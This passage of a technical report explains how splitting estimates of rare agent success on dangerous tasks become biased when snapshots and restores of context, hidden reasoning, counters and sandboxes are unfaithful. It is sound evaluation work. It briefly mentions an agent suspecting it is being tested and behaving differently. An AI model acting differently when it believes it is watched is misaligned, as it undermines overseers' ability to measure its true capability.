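The bias usually grows with the number of levels. Suppose every stretch of the task has a pass rate of 0.2 when Z has the good value and 0.02 when it has the bad one, and each restart redraws Z.

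| Stretches of the task | True success rate | Average estimate | Truth divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0202 | 0.0121 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.00016 | 0.000016 | 9.9 |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case. A hidden variable equals one with probability r, and an attempt at either of two milestones succeeds exactly when the variable equals one. From a fresh start, the agent passes each milestone at rate r, so multiplying the two rates gives r². But a run that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true completion rate is r. With r = 0.01, the product is one hundredth of the true rate.

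If we know only the pass rate of each stretch with Z drawn afresh, the true success rate could be as high as the lowest of those rates. With pass rates of 0.11 and 0.155, it could be anything from 0 to 0.11. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mention a similar limit in software reliability, for systems that fail only if every component fails. If the component failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately provides no better guarantee than testing the whole system.

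### How losses compound

The evaluators may be able to limit how much each restart loses without knowing exactly what it changes. Suppose that at every level, the average of V over the runs that arrive is at least 1 − d times as large after the restart as before it. Every successful run crosses every level, so cₖ₋₁ is the average of V before the restart at level k and cₖ is the average after it, again counting zero for runs that never get there. It follows that cₖ ≥ (1 − d)cₖ₋₁. Applying this at all m levels gives p_R ≥ (1 − d)ᵐ p, or

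p ≤ p_R/(1 − d)ᵐ.

If each restart may lose a tenth of V (d = 0.1), the true probability could be up to 1.69 times the splitting estimate after five restarts and up to 2.87 times after ten. If each restart may lose half of V, the true probability could be up to 32 times the estimate after five restarts.

We can't improve this bound without knowing more about the restarts, because if each one crashes a clone with probability d and otherwise works perfectly, p_R is exactly (1 − d)ᵐ p. Lobel and Parr find the same pattern in the simulation lemma. The usual proof adds the full error again at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. They instead track how much the two processes' distributions over states still overlap. If each step preserves at least a share 1 − d of the overlap, at least (1 − d)ᵗ remains after t steps. With d = 0.1, adding the losses over twenty steps gives 200%, while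 multiplying the shares leaves 12% of the overlap. In their worst-case example, a model wrongly moves to a worthless state with a fixed probability at each step, much like a restart that sometimes crashes the clone.

The compounding affects how many levels the evaluators should use, because more levels reduce the variance but require more restarts. For a task with p = 10⁻⁶, the evaluators could use six stretches, each passed by one run in ten, or three, each passed by one run in a hundred. The table gives the typical error, combining bias and scatter, as a share of p. These figures are approximate because they ignore dependence between clones. The unfaithful restarts crash one clone in ten at random, and each crash counts as a failure.

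| Restarts and total number of starts | Six stretches, five restarts | Three stretches, two restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, 6,000 starts | 23% | 39% |
| One in ten crashes, 6,000 starts | 43% | 38% |
| One in ten crashes, 60,000 starts | 41% | 22% |

Six stretches are clearly better than three when restarts are faithful, but with the crashes, three are slightly better for a small batch and much better for a large one. Using ten times as many starts barely reduces the error of the six-stretch design, because nearly all of that error is bias.

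### Rare faults with large effects

The bound depends on d, the share of V that a restart loses. Evaluators are more likely to know how often a restore goes wrong than to know d, but that frequency can be a poor guide to the bias.

Suppose one run in 100 reaches a level and one in 10,000 of those completes the task, so p = 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶. The restore works perfectly 999 times in 1,000. Once in 1,000 it attaches a shared folder in which an earlier clone left a nearly finished solution, and from there the agent succeeds half the time. The average of V after a restart is

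0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0006.

This is six times the correct value, which makes the estimate six times too high. Out of 10,000 clones, about ten start with the stray solution and five of them succeed, while the 9,990 correct clones produce one success. If the evaluators inspected 100 clones at random, they would have a 90% chance of missing the fault. They would be much more likely to find it by checking where the successful clones started.

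The simulation lemma doesn't give a useful guarantee here. A fault in one restore in 1,000 can change the probability of success after the level by at most 0.001. Since one run in 100 reaches the level, the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.00001. This limit is ten times p, and the actual error is half the limit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that better simulators will have to come from better training objectives rather than from sharper analysis of the error. Similarly, evaluators would have to make the fault rarer or show that it doesn't lead to states with a high V to get a tighter limit.

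A fault that lowers the estimate usually does less harm than one that raises it. If one restore in 1,000, at random, lands in a state from which the run cannot succeed, the estimate falls by only 0.1%. The drop can be much larger if the fault depends on the state. In the earlier example, one working import in twenty came from a clean installation, and all the successes came from those. If a clean installation left a small background service running and the snapshot did not capture it, a fault in only 5% of restores could reduce the estimate to zero.

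Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, explain in general terms why it matters more which runs are affected than how many faults occur. They study how a rare event's probability p responds to small changes in a model's parameters. The relative change in p depends on how much the parameter alters each run's probability, averaged over only the runs in which the event happens. A change could therefore leave typical runs almost the same but have a large effect on the rare successes. They point out that a standard bound based on all runs is of little use because it grows in proportion to 1/√p, which is a factor of 1,000 at p = 10⁻⁶.

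### Restores that fail outright

Sometimes a clone doesn't start, perhaps because the sandbox won't boot. Evaluators can count the clone as a failed run, leave it out of the calculation, or retry the restore.

Suppose 100 runs reach a level. Twenty are in promising states with V = 0.2 and 80 are in poor states with V = 0.01, so the correct average is 0.048. In one case, restores from promising states fail half the time, perhaps because these sandboxes contain more files and running programs. In the other, restores from poor states fail half the time, perhaps because the agent damaged the sandbox. In both cases, all other restores work.

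| Treatment of failed restores | Promising states fail | Poor states fail |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failed runs | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Leave out | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Repeat until the restore works | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Counting failed restores as failed runs makes the estimate too low, unless the lost clones had no chance of success. Leaving them out is correct if the failures are unrelated to V, since the remaining clones then have the right mix of states. Otherwise, leaving them out can bias the estimate in either direction. Retrying the restore from the same snapshot removes the bias if every snapshot eventually restores and the successful restores are faithful, because each state then gets its full number of clones. Replacing a failed clone with one from a different snapshot loses this advantage, because it gives more clones to the states that are easier to restore.

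### When the parent keeps running

In the version with fixed levels, all ten clones go through the restart. The evaluators could instead let the parent continue and start only nine clones from its snapshot. With one level, a tenth of the weight goes to uninterrupted runs, so the bias falls by a tenth. In the first server example, the average estimate would rise from 0.0004 to 0.00046.

The adaptive algorithm of Bréhier and colleagues works similarly. It restarts only the copies that replace discarded paths, while surviving paths keep the futures they already have. This may not limit the bias much, because the algorithm goes through many rounds.

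In a simplified case, the score rises continuously and the algorithm discards one of N paths in each round. Each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so reaching a probability of p takes about N × ln(1/p) rounds. In any round, a given path has about one chance in N of being the new copy, so a path in the final set has about ln(1/p) restarts in its ancestry, however large N is. For p = 10⁻⁶, that is about 14 restarts, compared with five when the evaluators use six fixed stretches. If the algorithm discards nine tenths of the paths in each round, the number falls to about five.

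Suppose each restart also kills the copy with probability d before it makes further progress. The algorithm then discards the dead copy and tries again, so it needs 1/(1 − d) times as many rounds. With many paths, the estimate approaches p raised to the power 1/(1 − d). For p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 0.1, this is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4.6 times too low. The same restarts made the estimate from the version with six fixed stretches 1.69 times too low.

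With unfaithful restarts, the estimate depends on the score and on how many paths the algorithm discards per round, since these determine where and how often it restarts. Bréhier and colleagues saw disagreements between unbiased versions of the algorithm, which they connect with "apparent bias", a known effect in splitting. More repetitions would bring those results together, but they wouldn't remove a difference caused by the restarts.

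### Which errors threaten an upper bound

A developer who wants to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task needs an upper bound on p. Restarts that lower V on average are the main concern here, because they make p_R lower than p. In the first server example, a large batch might give an upper confidence limit of 0.00045, and the developer would report that the agent succeeds less than once in 2,000 runs, when the true rate is once in 1,000. A small batch would probably give a wider interval that includes the true rate, so the extra runs would make the false claim look better supported.

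Many likely faults lower the estimate. A clone may lose notes, running programs or a working connection that the agent needed. Redrawing a hidden variable also lowers the estimate whenever the same conditions help throughout the task, which seems more common than conditions that help at one stage and hurt at another.

Restarts that raise V on average are safe for an upper bound. If no level has a negative term in the formula for p_R − p, then p ≤ p_R, so a valid upper confidence limit for p_R is also valid for p. The evaluators might choose restarts that err in the agent's favour, for example by giving each clone a full budget when they can't restore the exact amount left. They would still have to check that this doesn't harm the agent in some other way. A gain at one level may also hide a loss at another, as the extra tool calls partly hid the lost notes earlier. The evaluators can't rely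 on this, because changing the task or the model could remove the gain and leave the loss.

Another option is to count every failed restore as a success, which can only raise the estimate. For a rare event, this is often too cautious to be useful. If V is 0.0001 and one restore in 1,000 fails, the estimate becomes eleven times too high. Overestimates can lead a developer to hold back or restrict an agent that is less capable than it appears. They are also the dangerous errors for anyone trying to show that an agent can do a task, because that requires a lower bound on p.

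Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require more for their upper bounds, which cover many attempts by an agent that may adapt as it goes. After every possible history, the chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than in the evaluators' tests. The average result of splitting is at least p if restarting at each level doesn't lower V on average over the runs that reach that level. The average must be over those runs because fresh starts can pass at a different rate. In their example with the hidden variable, a fresh start passes the second milestone at rate r, while every run that reaches that stage passes it.

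## The model and its harness: when the transcript is enough

A restart changes V only if it changes something that V depends on. A part of the run belongs to the state if changing it would change the chance of success even when everything else the evaluators recorded stayed the same.

For example, the state includes the number of tool calls the coding agent has left, because a run with more calls left has more chances to repair the program. It doesn't include the colour of the progress bar on the evaluators' screen, because nothing in the run reads it.

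Whether the evaluators need to save a piece of state depends on what else the snapshot contains. If the transcript lists every tool call, they can count the calls used and don't need to save the counter. If they later shorten the transcript, they do need to save it. They therefore have to check again what needs saving whenever they drop something from the snapshot.

Evaluators can rarely measure V well enough to answer the question directly, but they can check whether anything later in the run reads the part or reacts to it. If nothing does, they can leave it out; otherwise, the safe choice is to save it. Adaptive splitting needs a stricter test because its levels depend on how the clones progress. The state must then also include any part that changes the clones' progress, even if it doesn't change their chance of success.

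### The model depends only on its tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The server draws one token according to those probabilities and the sampling settings, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. The model keeps no state between calls. Servers often store intermediate results to save time, but they can recompute these from the tokens, apart from small numerical differences.

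*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) states as a theorem that a language model with a finite context window is a Markov chain. The states are the token sequences that fit in the context window, which is the longest input the model can take. Each step appends one token and, if the window is full, deletes the oldest. The next step depends only on the current sequence, not on how the model arrived at it. Giving a clone the exact tokens, with the same weights and sampling settings, is therefore a faithful restart of the model alone.

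Restoring the transcript alone does not faithfully restart the whole agent. The theorem assumes a fixed rule for deleting old tokens, but an agent's harness may remove or rewrite text based on its own variables. The next tool result also depends on the state of the sandbox.

The settings can be harder to save than they look. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, the API writes the reasoning settings into the prompt, so a clone with different settings starts from different tokens. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models explains that a harness can change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation by inserting an update into the history, but the API's responses still report the original effort. If evaluators saved the reported value and lost the update, their clones would run at the wrong effort. If the update had raised the effort, this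 mistake would probably lower V.

### The same text in different tokens

A transcript usually stores text, and several token sequences can produce the same text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), which describes software for training agents, gives the example of a model producing "Hel" and "lo" as two tokens. Converting the saved text back into tokens gives a single token for "Hello". Tool calls can change too, because some software parses each call and writes it out again with extra spaces.

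Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, measured how much tokenization matters by giving models randomly tokenized text. Across 20 benchmarks, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance. Some unusual tokenizations helped, such as grouping the digits of large numbers from the right, which improved arithmetic by 33%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that the effect varies between languages.

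Reloading a transcript usually changes only a few tokens, so it probably affects V less than random splitting does, and it could raise or lower it. But small losses compound. If V fell by 6.6% at each of five restarts, the estimate would be 29% too low.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by saving the tokens, not just the text. *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a setting in vLLM's model-serving software that returns the exact tokens of each prompt and response. LMSYS's software keeps a running list of tokens and only adds to the end. It also checks the list for errors, but the check ignores differences that leave the text unchanged, so evaluators would need a stricter check.

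The clone should receive the tokens that the original run would have received next, which aren't always the ones the model produced. As LMSYS notes, many serving systems rebuild the prompt from stored messages at every call. In such a system, the original run would have received "Hello" as one token at its next step, even if the model had produced it as several. The stored messages are then enough, as long as the clone uses the same software to convert them into tokens.

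### Reasoning that the transcript omits

Many models produce reasoning tokens before they respond, and the models' developers often hide these tokens. The coding agent might reason that the newest version of the package would break the program, then request the older one without explaining why. A clone without that reasoning wouldn't know why the older version was installed and might upgrade it.

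Anthropic's API never returns the raw reasoning as readable text. It returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default on many models, no reasoning text. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the server decrypts when the harness sends it back. The evaluators need these encrypted copies too, even though a transcript with only the summaries may look complete. With OpenAI's API, the harness can carry reasoning forward either by referring to an earlier response that OpenAI has stored or by keeping the encrypted reasoning and resending the full history.

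Models differ in how much of their earlier reasoning they receive. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 use only the reasoning from the current turn, while the GPT-5.6 models also use reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic's older models keep only the current turn's reasoning, but Anthropic counts a whole series of tool calls and results as one turn, which ends when the model completes its answer. The coding agent's entire run could therefore be a single turn, and even an older model would have all of its reasoning available. A clone should receive exactly the reasoning that the original would have had.

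Saving the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the clone will receive it. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API removes a piece of reasoning if the harness has edited or inserted anything before it in the history. It also does this if the harness switches to another model family or another organisation's account. The API's response can list these removals and the reasons for them, so evaluators can check for them.

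With Anthropic's newest models, changing the earlier history can also cause an error. But a clone that starts without an error may still be unfaithful, because reasoning can be lost without one. The API drops reasoning that the new model can't read, and reasoning from some models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. Evaluators who made the initial runs in one account and the clones in another could lose all the reasoning without noticing. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the API accepts some histories without their reasoning, but tells developers to send back any reasoning they have.

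Losing the agent's earlier reasoning probably lowers the estimate in most cases. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that access to earlier reasoning improves performance. But losing that reasoning could raise V if the agent had settled on a bad plan or had decided not to continue with a dangerous task.

Losing a single label can also change the result. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that the harness label each of the model's messages as either an interim comment or a final answer. OpenAI warns that without these labels, a comment made before a tool call may be mistaken for a final answer. The run could then stop early and count as a failure, which would lower the estimate.

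### Summaries and memory files

When a long run nears its context limit, the harness may replace most of the earlier conversation with a short summary. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) names Claude Code, aider and Codex as coding agents that do this. After that, the context consists of the summary and whatever follows it, so the snapshot must include the exact summary. Restarting the clone from the full transcript would restore details the agent had lost, which would usually raise the estimate.

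If each clone writes a new summary, the restart draws the summary again, as it did with the package server, and this causes a different error. Suppose only some summaries mention that the agent needs the older version of the package, and this note helps a run both before and after the level. The note will be more common in the summaries of runs that reach the level than in new summaries, so the estimate will be too low.

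A new summary is correct if the original run would also have written one after the level. The harness should then write it at the same point, so the snapshot must include whatever the harness uses to decide when to summarise. A restart that triggers a summary early will usually lower V, because the agent loses details sooner.

Some agents also keep memory files, which are notes they write during a run and read later. Some harnesses store these files outside the sandbox, so a copy of the sandbox doesn't include them. Each clone needs its own copy of the notes as they stood when the parent's run reached the level. Missing notes usually lower the estimate. Notes from another clone, or from later in the parent's run, usually raise it because the agent can read about work it hasn't done yet.

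### A model that changes between snapshot and restart

The model's weights are part of the state, though evaluators may overlook them because all runs in an experiment normally use the same model. A provider can replace the model behind a name while snapshots are stored. Suppose a task has two stretches, and the old model completes each with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.2. The true success rates are 0.01 for the old model and 0.04 for the new one. If the provider changes the model between the two stretches, the estimate averages 0.02, which is wrong for both models.

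The evaluators should record the exact model version and check that the clones use it. If the provider has withdrawn that version, they have to start over with a new one. Continuing with a more capable model usually makes the estimate too high for the old model, but the clone can also lose its earlier reasoning in the switch. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, but Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1.

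A harness may also switch models during an ordinary run, for instance after the first model refuses a request. The snapshot then has to record which model the run was using.

### Turn counters and token budgets

A harness usually limits the number of turns, tokens, or both, and evaluators can't always tell from the transcript how many are left. Hidden reasoning counts as output tokens in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, so a count of the visible text would be too low. The snapshot should therefore record the harness's own counters, which may include minor ones such as the number of retries left for a badly formed tool call.

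Resetting a counter usually raises the estimate. If the budget is fifty tool calls and the harness resets the count at two levels, a line of descent can use up to 150 calls. A restart that counts reloading the clone's context against the budget usually lowers the estimate, because it leaves less of the budget for the task.

Some harnesses show the model how much of its budget remains. A clone whose counter has been reset might read that it has ten calls left and, one step later, that it has forty-nine. The agent could then change its plans in ways it never would in an ordinary run.

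### Unfinished tool calls and sub-agents

If the evaluators take a snapshot while a command is running, the context contains the model's request but no result. The clone can continue as the original would have only if the snapshot also captures the running command. If the restart drops the request, the agent may wait for a result that never comes or have to repeat the step, which usually lowers V. If the restart runs the command again, it may do no harm, as with installing a package, but a command that adds a line to a file would add it twice. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by pausing the run after the harness has received every result and before it calls the model again.

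An agent may also give part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own context. In the systems that Hugging Face describes, the main agent receives only a summary of the sub-agent's work. Once the sub-agent has finished, that summary is in the main agent's context, and the evaluators need nothing else from the sub-agent unless the main agent can call it again. While a sub-agent is still working, the snapshot also has to include its context, its counters, its unfinished calls and any unread messages between it and the main agent. Losing a sub-agent's work usually lowers the estimate of V, though restarting the sub-agent with a fresh budget could raise it.

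### What agent frameworks restore

Many developers build agents with frameworks, software libraries that can save a run and resume it later. This feature is mainly meant to let a run survive a crash or wait for a person's approval, but evaluators might also use it to clone runs. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks resume a run. Most of the tests used simple programs in place of a language model, so sampling could not affect their results. Khan recorded the programs' actions in logs outside the frameworks.

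Khan, an independent researcher, is the only author. The test code and data are private until publication, so outsiders can't yet use them to check the results. The results apply only to particular versions and ways of resuming.

| Framework | Second answer from the same saved point | Completed work after a restore |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Returns the first answer's outcome | Runs again after a crash, but not after a planned pause |
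| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Follows the second answer | Depends on how the developer sets up the pause; the documentation warns of repeats |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Not tested | Runs again |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Not tested | Doesn't run again, but the run can't resume after a crash inside a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not tested | Doesn't run again |

In the LangGraph test, a program paused for approval. Khan approved the request, then returned to the same saved point and refused it. LangGraph stored the refusal but acted on the earlier approval. Khan repeated the test with agents running on each of two Claude models, and the same thing happened in all 40 runs with each.

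The effect on a splitting estimate depends on what the answer contains. Suppose it is a simulated user's randomly drawn reply. If all ten clones receive the first clone's reply and the levels are fixed, only the estimate's variance increases, as with shared random numbers. But if the evaluators use the answer to give each clone the address of its own sandbox, sharing the first clone's answer would put all ten in the same sandbox. They could then use or damage one another's work, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

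Repeating completed work can bias the estimate even if the repeated action does no harm. Suppose a step gets the import working one time in ten. If the restart undoes that step and runs it again, nine in ten clones lose the progress that brought their parents to the level, so the estimate is far too low.

Evaluators may miss such repeats if they inspect only the framework's saved state. In one CrewAI test, the first step finished and the second failed. When Khan restored the run, the first step ran again. CrewAI had rebuilt its counter from the beginning, so the counter ended at the correct value, and only the outside log showed that the action had happened twice.

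Khan also had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once. With 16 processes, the approved action happened 16 times. That is a serious fault if the action is a payment, but in splitting, each clone is supposed to carry out its own action. The problem for evaluators is that, after the test with two processes, LangGraph's saved state showed only one of the two branches. Runs with separate saved histories did not interfere with one another, so evaluators would do better to give each clone its own history.

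Other systems change the copy on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a system for running agents that can acquire new tools and copy themselves. It describes an agent's state with fourteen components, including its memory, tools, permissions, budgets, message queue and sub-agents. Evaluators could use this as a starting list for a snapshot. However, the system also aims to prevent an agent from gaining permissions by making copies, so a fork differs from its parent in several ways:

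- It discards any actions that the model had requested but the system had not yet carried out.
- It loses permissions that have expired, that someone has revoked, or that allow only a limited number of uses.
- It reserves its saved budget from what the current parent has available, so ten forks would compete for the same allowance.

These rules make sense for security, but most of them can lower V. For example, if the coding agent had permission to download one more package, its forks would not have that permission. An upper bound based on such forks could be too low, so evaluators would need a way to give every fork the permissions and budget its parent had at the level.

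### Telling the agent that it was restored

A harness might begin a clone with a message such as "Your session was interrupted and has now resumed." The uninterrupted run would not have received this message, so the clone's context is different even if everything else is a perfect copy. The message could raise or lower V, since the agent may use up tool calls checking its files, or suspect that it is in a test and behave differently.

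Even a user message that contains only "continue" can change what else the model receives. According to LMSYS, the software that prepares prompts for some models, including Qwen3 and Kimi K2, removes reasoning from before the latest user message by default. If the restart adds a user message, the clone loses reasoning that the original would still have had. Adding the notice to the instructions at the start of the context would change the earlier history, which can make OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models drop or reject the reasoning that follows.

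The message causes no bias if every run receives it at the same point, including runs the evaluators don't restart. Splitting then estimates the success rate of agents that receive the message, which may differ from the rate in ordinary use. Leaving the message out is closer to ordinary use, but the agent may still notice the restart if the clock has jumped or a login has expired.

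## Copying the sandbox: files, processes and several machines

Even if the evaluators restore an agent's context perfectly, it may describe a sandbox that the clone doesn't have. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, a system that trains coding agents by resuming partly finished attempts, write the state after t turns as a pair:

sₜ = (eₜ, hₜ).

Here eₜ is the environment and hₜ is the context that the harness keeps. A turn is one response from the model together with the results of all the tool calls in it. Each turn has three steps:

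1. aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ). The model draws its response aₜ from probabilities that depend only on the context.
2. (eₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | eₜ, aₜ). The tool calls run in the environment, which changes it and produces the results oₜ₊₁.
3. hₜ₊₁ = Update(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). The harness works out the new context.

Tool call results are the model's only source of information about the environment e, and most of them show only a small part of it. Two runs can therefore have the same context but different environments, and nobody will notice until a later command depends on the difference.

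Suppose the evaluators restore the coding agent's context but start the clone in a fresh sandbox, as happens with frameworks that save only the conversation. The context includes the installer's success message, but the sandbox doesn't have the package. Since h is the same, the clone chooses its next action with the same probabilities as the original, but it gets a different result. It edits the program, runs the visible tests and sees an import error. It may use tool calls to reinstall the package, or it may look for the mistake in its latest edit. Either usually lowers V, although V could rise if the first installation was flawed and the second is clean.

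### How much a partial copy loses

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents lose in this way. For each of three coding agents, they chose 100 tasks that the agent had completed in an ordinary run, and recorded the model's responses. They then reran each task from the recording, crashed the sandbox once at a random point, recovered it, and continued with the recorded responses. The table gives the share of tasks that still succeeded.

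| Agent and benchmark | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Conversation, files and processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

In SWE-bench, the agent repairs a software project and is graded on the final code, so restoring the files was enough to copy the sandbox. Terminal-Bench checks the state of the sandbox, and its tasks often depend on a program that is still running.

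In a separate test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, Wu and colleagues compared recordings with a live model. With only the conversation restored, 6% of the recordings and 28% of the live runs succeeded. With the files restored as well, 48% of the recordings and 34% of the live runs succeeded. Unlike a recording, the live agent could react to problems such as a missing package. It could repair some of the damage, but it also made corrections that disturbed the run further. All 50 tasks had succeeded once before, so some of the live failures could have been due to chance on a second attempt. Chance seems a minor factor, because the live agent solved all 50 when it started again from the beginning after the crash.

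If each restart kept 34% of V, a splitting estimate with two restarts would be about 12% of the true probability. The crashes in this test came at random points, whereas a real evaluation would restart runs at milestones, so the loss would depend on where those milestones fall.

The 100% results are weaker evidence that a full copy is faithful. Every recorded run had succeeded, so the test could detect a restart turning success into failure, but not the reverse. It also can't rule out that full recovery makes a small share of runs fail. If it made 3% fail, an agent would still succeed on all 100 of its tasks about one time in twenty.

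### Four ways to rebuild a sandbox

Evaluators can copy a sandbox by rerunning the recorded commands, copying the files, saving the running processes along with the files, or taking a snapshot of a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed these methods on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A search program repeatedly returned the agent to earlier points, making about 26 saves and 28 restores per task. The tests ran on a server with 96 processor cores and fast solid-state storage.

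| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whatever the same commands recreate | Anything that turns out differently | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| File copy | The directories copied | Running processes and their memory | 0.14 s | 0.33 s |
| Processes and files | Also the memory and open files of the saved processes | Changes to the operating system outside those processes | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
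| Virtual machine | Memory, operating system and disk | Everything outside the machine | 0.65 to 1.07 s | 0.42 to 2.57 s |

In the table, the save time for replay is the time to copy the starting files once. The file copying times cover only the file part of the method that saves both processes and files. The virtual machine times are ranges over three systems. Evaluators who use a virtual machine snapshot should check that it includes the disk, because the basic snapshot in Firecracker, a common virtual machine program, saves memory but not the disk, which has to be copied separately.

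DeltaBox itself took 0.011 seconds to save and 0.002 seconds to restore. It records only what has changed since the last save, and it keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process from which it can quickly start new ones. However, its clones run inside one virtual machine and share the operating system's kernel and all files outside the task's repository, neither of which DeltaBox saves. If the coding agent in one clone installed a package outside the repository, the other clones might find it, much like the stray solution in the shared folder.

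Speed matters a lot in a search that restores constantly, but much less in splitting with fixed levels. The first batch of 1,000 runs needed 194 snapshots and 1,940 restores. Even with the slowest of the virtual machine systems, all the restores would take less than an hour and a half, compared with more than a thousand hours of agent time if a full run lasts an hour. So evaluators can choose the most complete method they have.

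Adaptive splitting is more demanding because it may need a snapshot after every turn. In Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench recordings, half of the turns took less than 3.34 seconds, and they expected about 117 turns per task. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving files and processes after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. Saving the processes caused most of the delay. A file snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, but saving 64 processes of 1 GB each at the same time took 47 seconds. If commands have time limits, a delay like this could make some of them fail, and saving the state would then change V.

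Crab avoids most of this work by tracking what each turn changes in the operating system and saving only lasting changes. It skipped 87% of Claude Code's turns. Wu and colleagues labelled 2,063 of iFlow's turns by hand and found no changes that Crab had missed.

### Replaying the recorded commands

To replay a run, the evaluators start a fresh sandbox and execute the recorded commands in order. They don't call the model, so the randomness of its responses doesn't affect the replay, but the environment must respond as it did the first time. If each of 100 commands repeats its original effect with an independent probability of 0.99 (an invented figure), the whole replay matches with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

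The evaluators can compare each result with the recorded one and discard any replay that differs, but this favours states that are easy to rebuild. Suppose half the runs reached the level after 50 commands and half after 150, and that replays match 61% of the time for the short route and 22% for the long one. If V is 0.01 after the short route and 0.1 after the long one, the correct average is 0.055. The average over the matching replays is 0.034, because most of them took the short route.

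Repeating the replay for each run until it matches removes this bias and provides the correct random draw of a hidden variable that the unbiasedness proof requires. The model chose its actions from the context alone, and the context is the same in the original run and in a matching replay. The unrecorded parts of the sandbox therefore follow the same distribution in matching replays as in all original runs with that record.

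The package servers show how this works. One replay in five starts on the newer server. If the same commands are four times as likely to get the import working there, half of the matching replays will be on the newer server, which is the correct share. For this to work:

- the record must include the results of the evaluators' level checks, so that a replay in which the import fails doesn't count as a match;
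- every run that reached the level must get its full number of clones;
- the fresh sandbox and any outside services must respond with the same probabilities as they did originally.

Repeated replay can take a long time. If the original run depended on something that happens once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 1,000 replays to get one match, and each replay has to run the tools again. Dong and colleagues' search went back at most 15 steps, so replaying a long run would probably take longer than their average of 14.2 seconds.

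An exact match may be almost impossible because the results contain timestamps, process numbers and the names of temporary directories. Liu and colleagues looked for states they could reuse between different runs of the same tasks, and found an identical history for only 2 of 248 runs but identical files for 91. Replays should match more often because they repeat the same commands, but these small details would still make an exact match difficult.

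Ignoring these details is safe only if nothing later depends on them. Suppose the transcript records that the agent started a server as process 4121, but in the replay the server is process 3987. If the agent later tries to stop process 4121, the command will fail or stop the wrong program.

### When a disk copy is enough

SPROUT copies only the disk, which is nearly sufficient because of how its harness runs tools. The harness runs every tool call as a shell command, waits for it to finish and doesn't allow background processes. Nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, so Liu and colleagues conclude that everything that persists between turns is on the disk. To make a clone, SPROUT starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk and pairs it with the context from the same turn.

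It never makes a clone partway through a turn. If one response contains three tool calls, the model has written all three before the first one runs, so no context matches the environment after only the first has run.

This argument covers only the processes the agent started. If the sandbox starts a database when it boots, the agent could change a setting that the database keeps only in memory, and the clone would lose that setting. Some systems also keep temporary files in memory, so a disk copy would miss those too.

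The rules also change the agent that the evaluators are measuring. An agent that can't leave a server running between commands has to start the server, run its test and stop the server within a single command. It also can't do other work during a long build. Splitting is unbiased for the agent under these rules, as long as the initial runs follow them too. But the agent might succeed more often without the rules, so an upper bound could be too low for the agent that the developer plans to release.

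Most Terminal-Bench tasks can still be solved under this restriction. With it in place, Qwen3.8-27B solved 49.4% of the tasks in version 2.1 in single attempts, and SPROUT's search solved 89.9%. We can't tell how much the restriction changes the model's success rate without results for the same model with background processes allowed.

SPROUT's search results don't estimate ordinary success rates, because SPROUT reads the failed attempts and the test's feedback, chooses where to resume, and writes the first new step. Restarting a failed run just before its mistake causes the same problem. Evaluators could use SPROUT's method of saving and restoring but choose the restart points with a valid splitting rule.

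Other tools save less than the whole disk. *Agent Checkpointing*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, recovers from crashes. Inspect restores the agent's saved state, its token and time counts, and by default only the home directory in the sandbox. If the coding agent had installed its package outside that directory, the clone would have the edited program but not the package. Evaluators can add more directories, but Inspect never saves cache directories or running processes. METR, which evaluates AI models, supports these checkpoints on its own platform but leaves them off by default.

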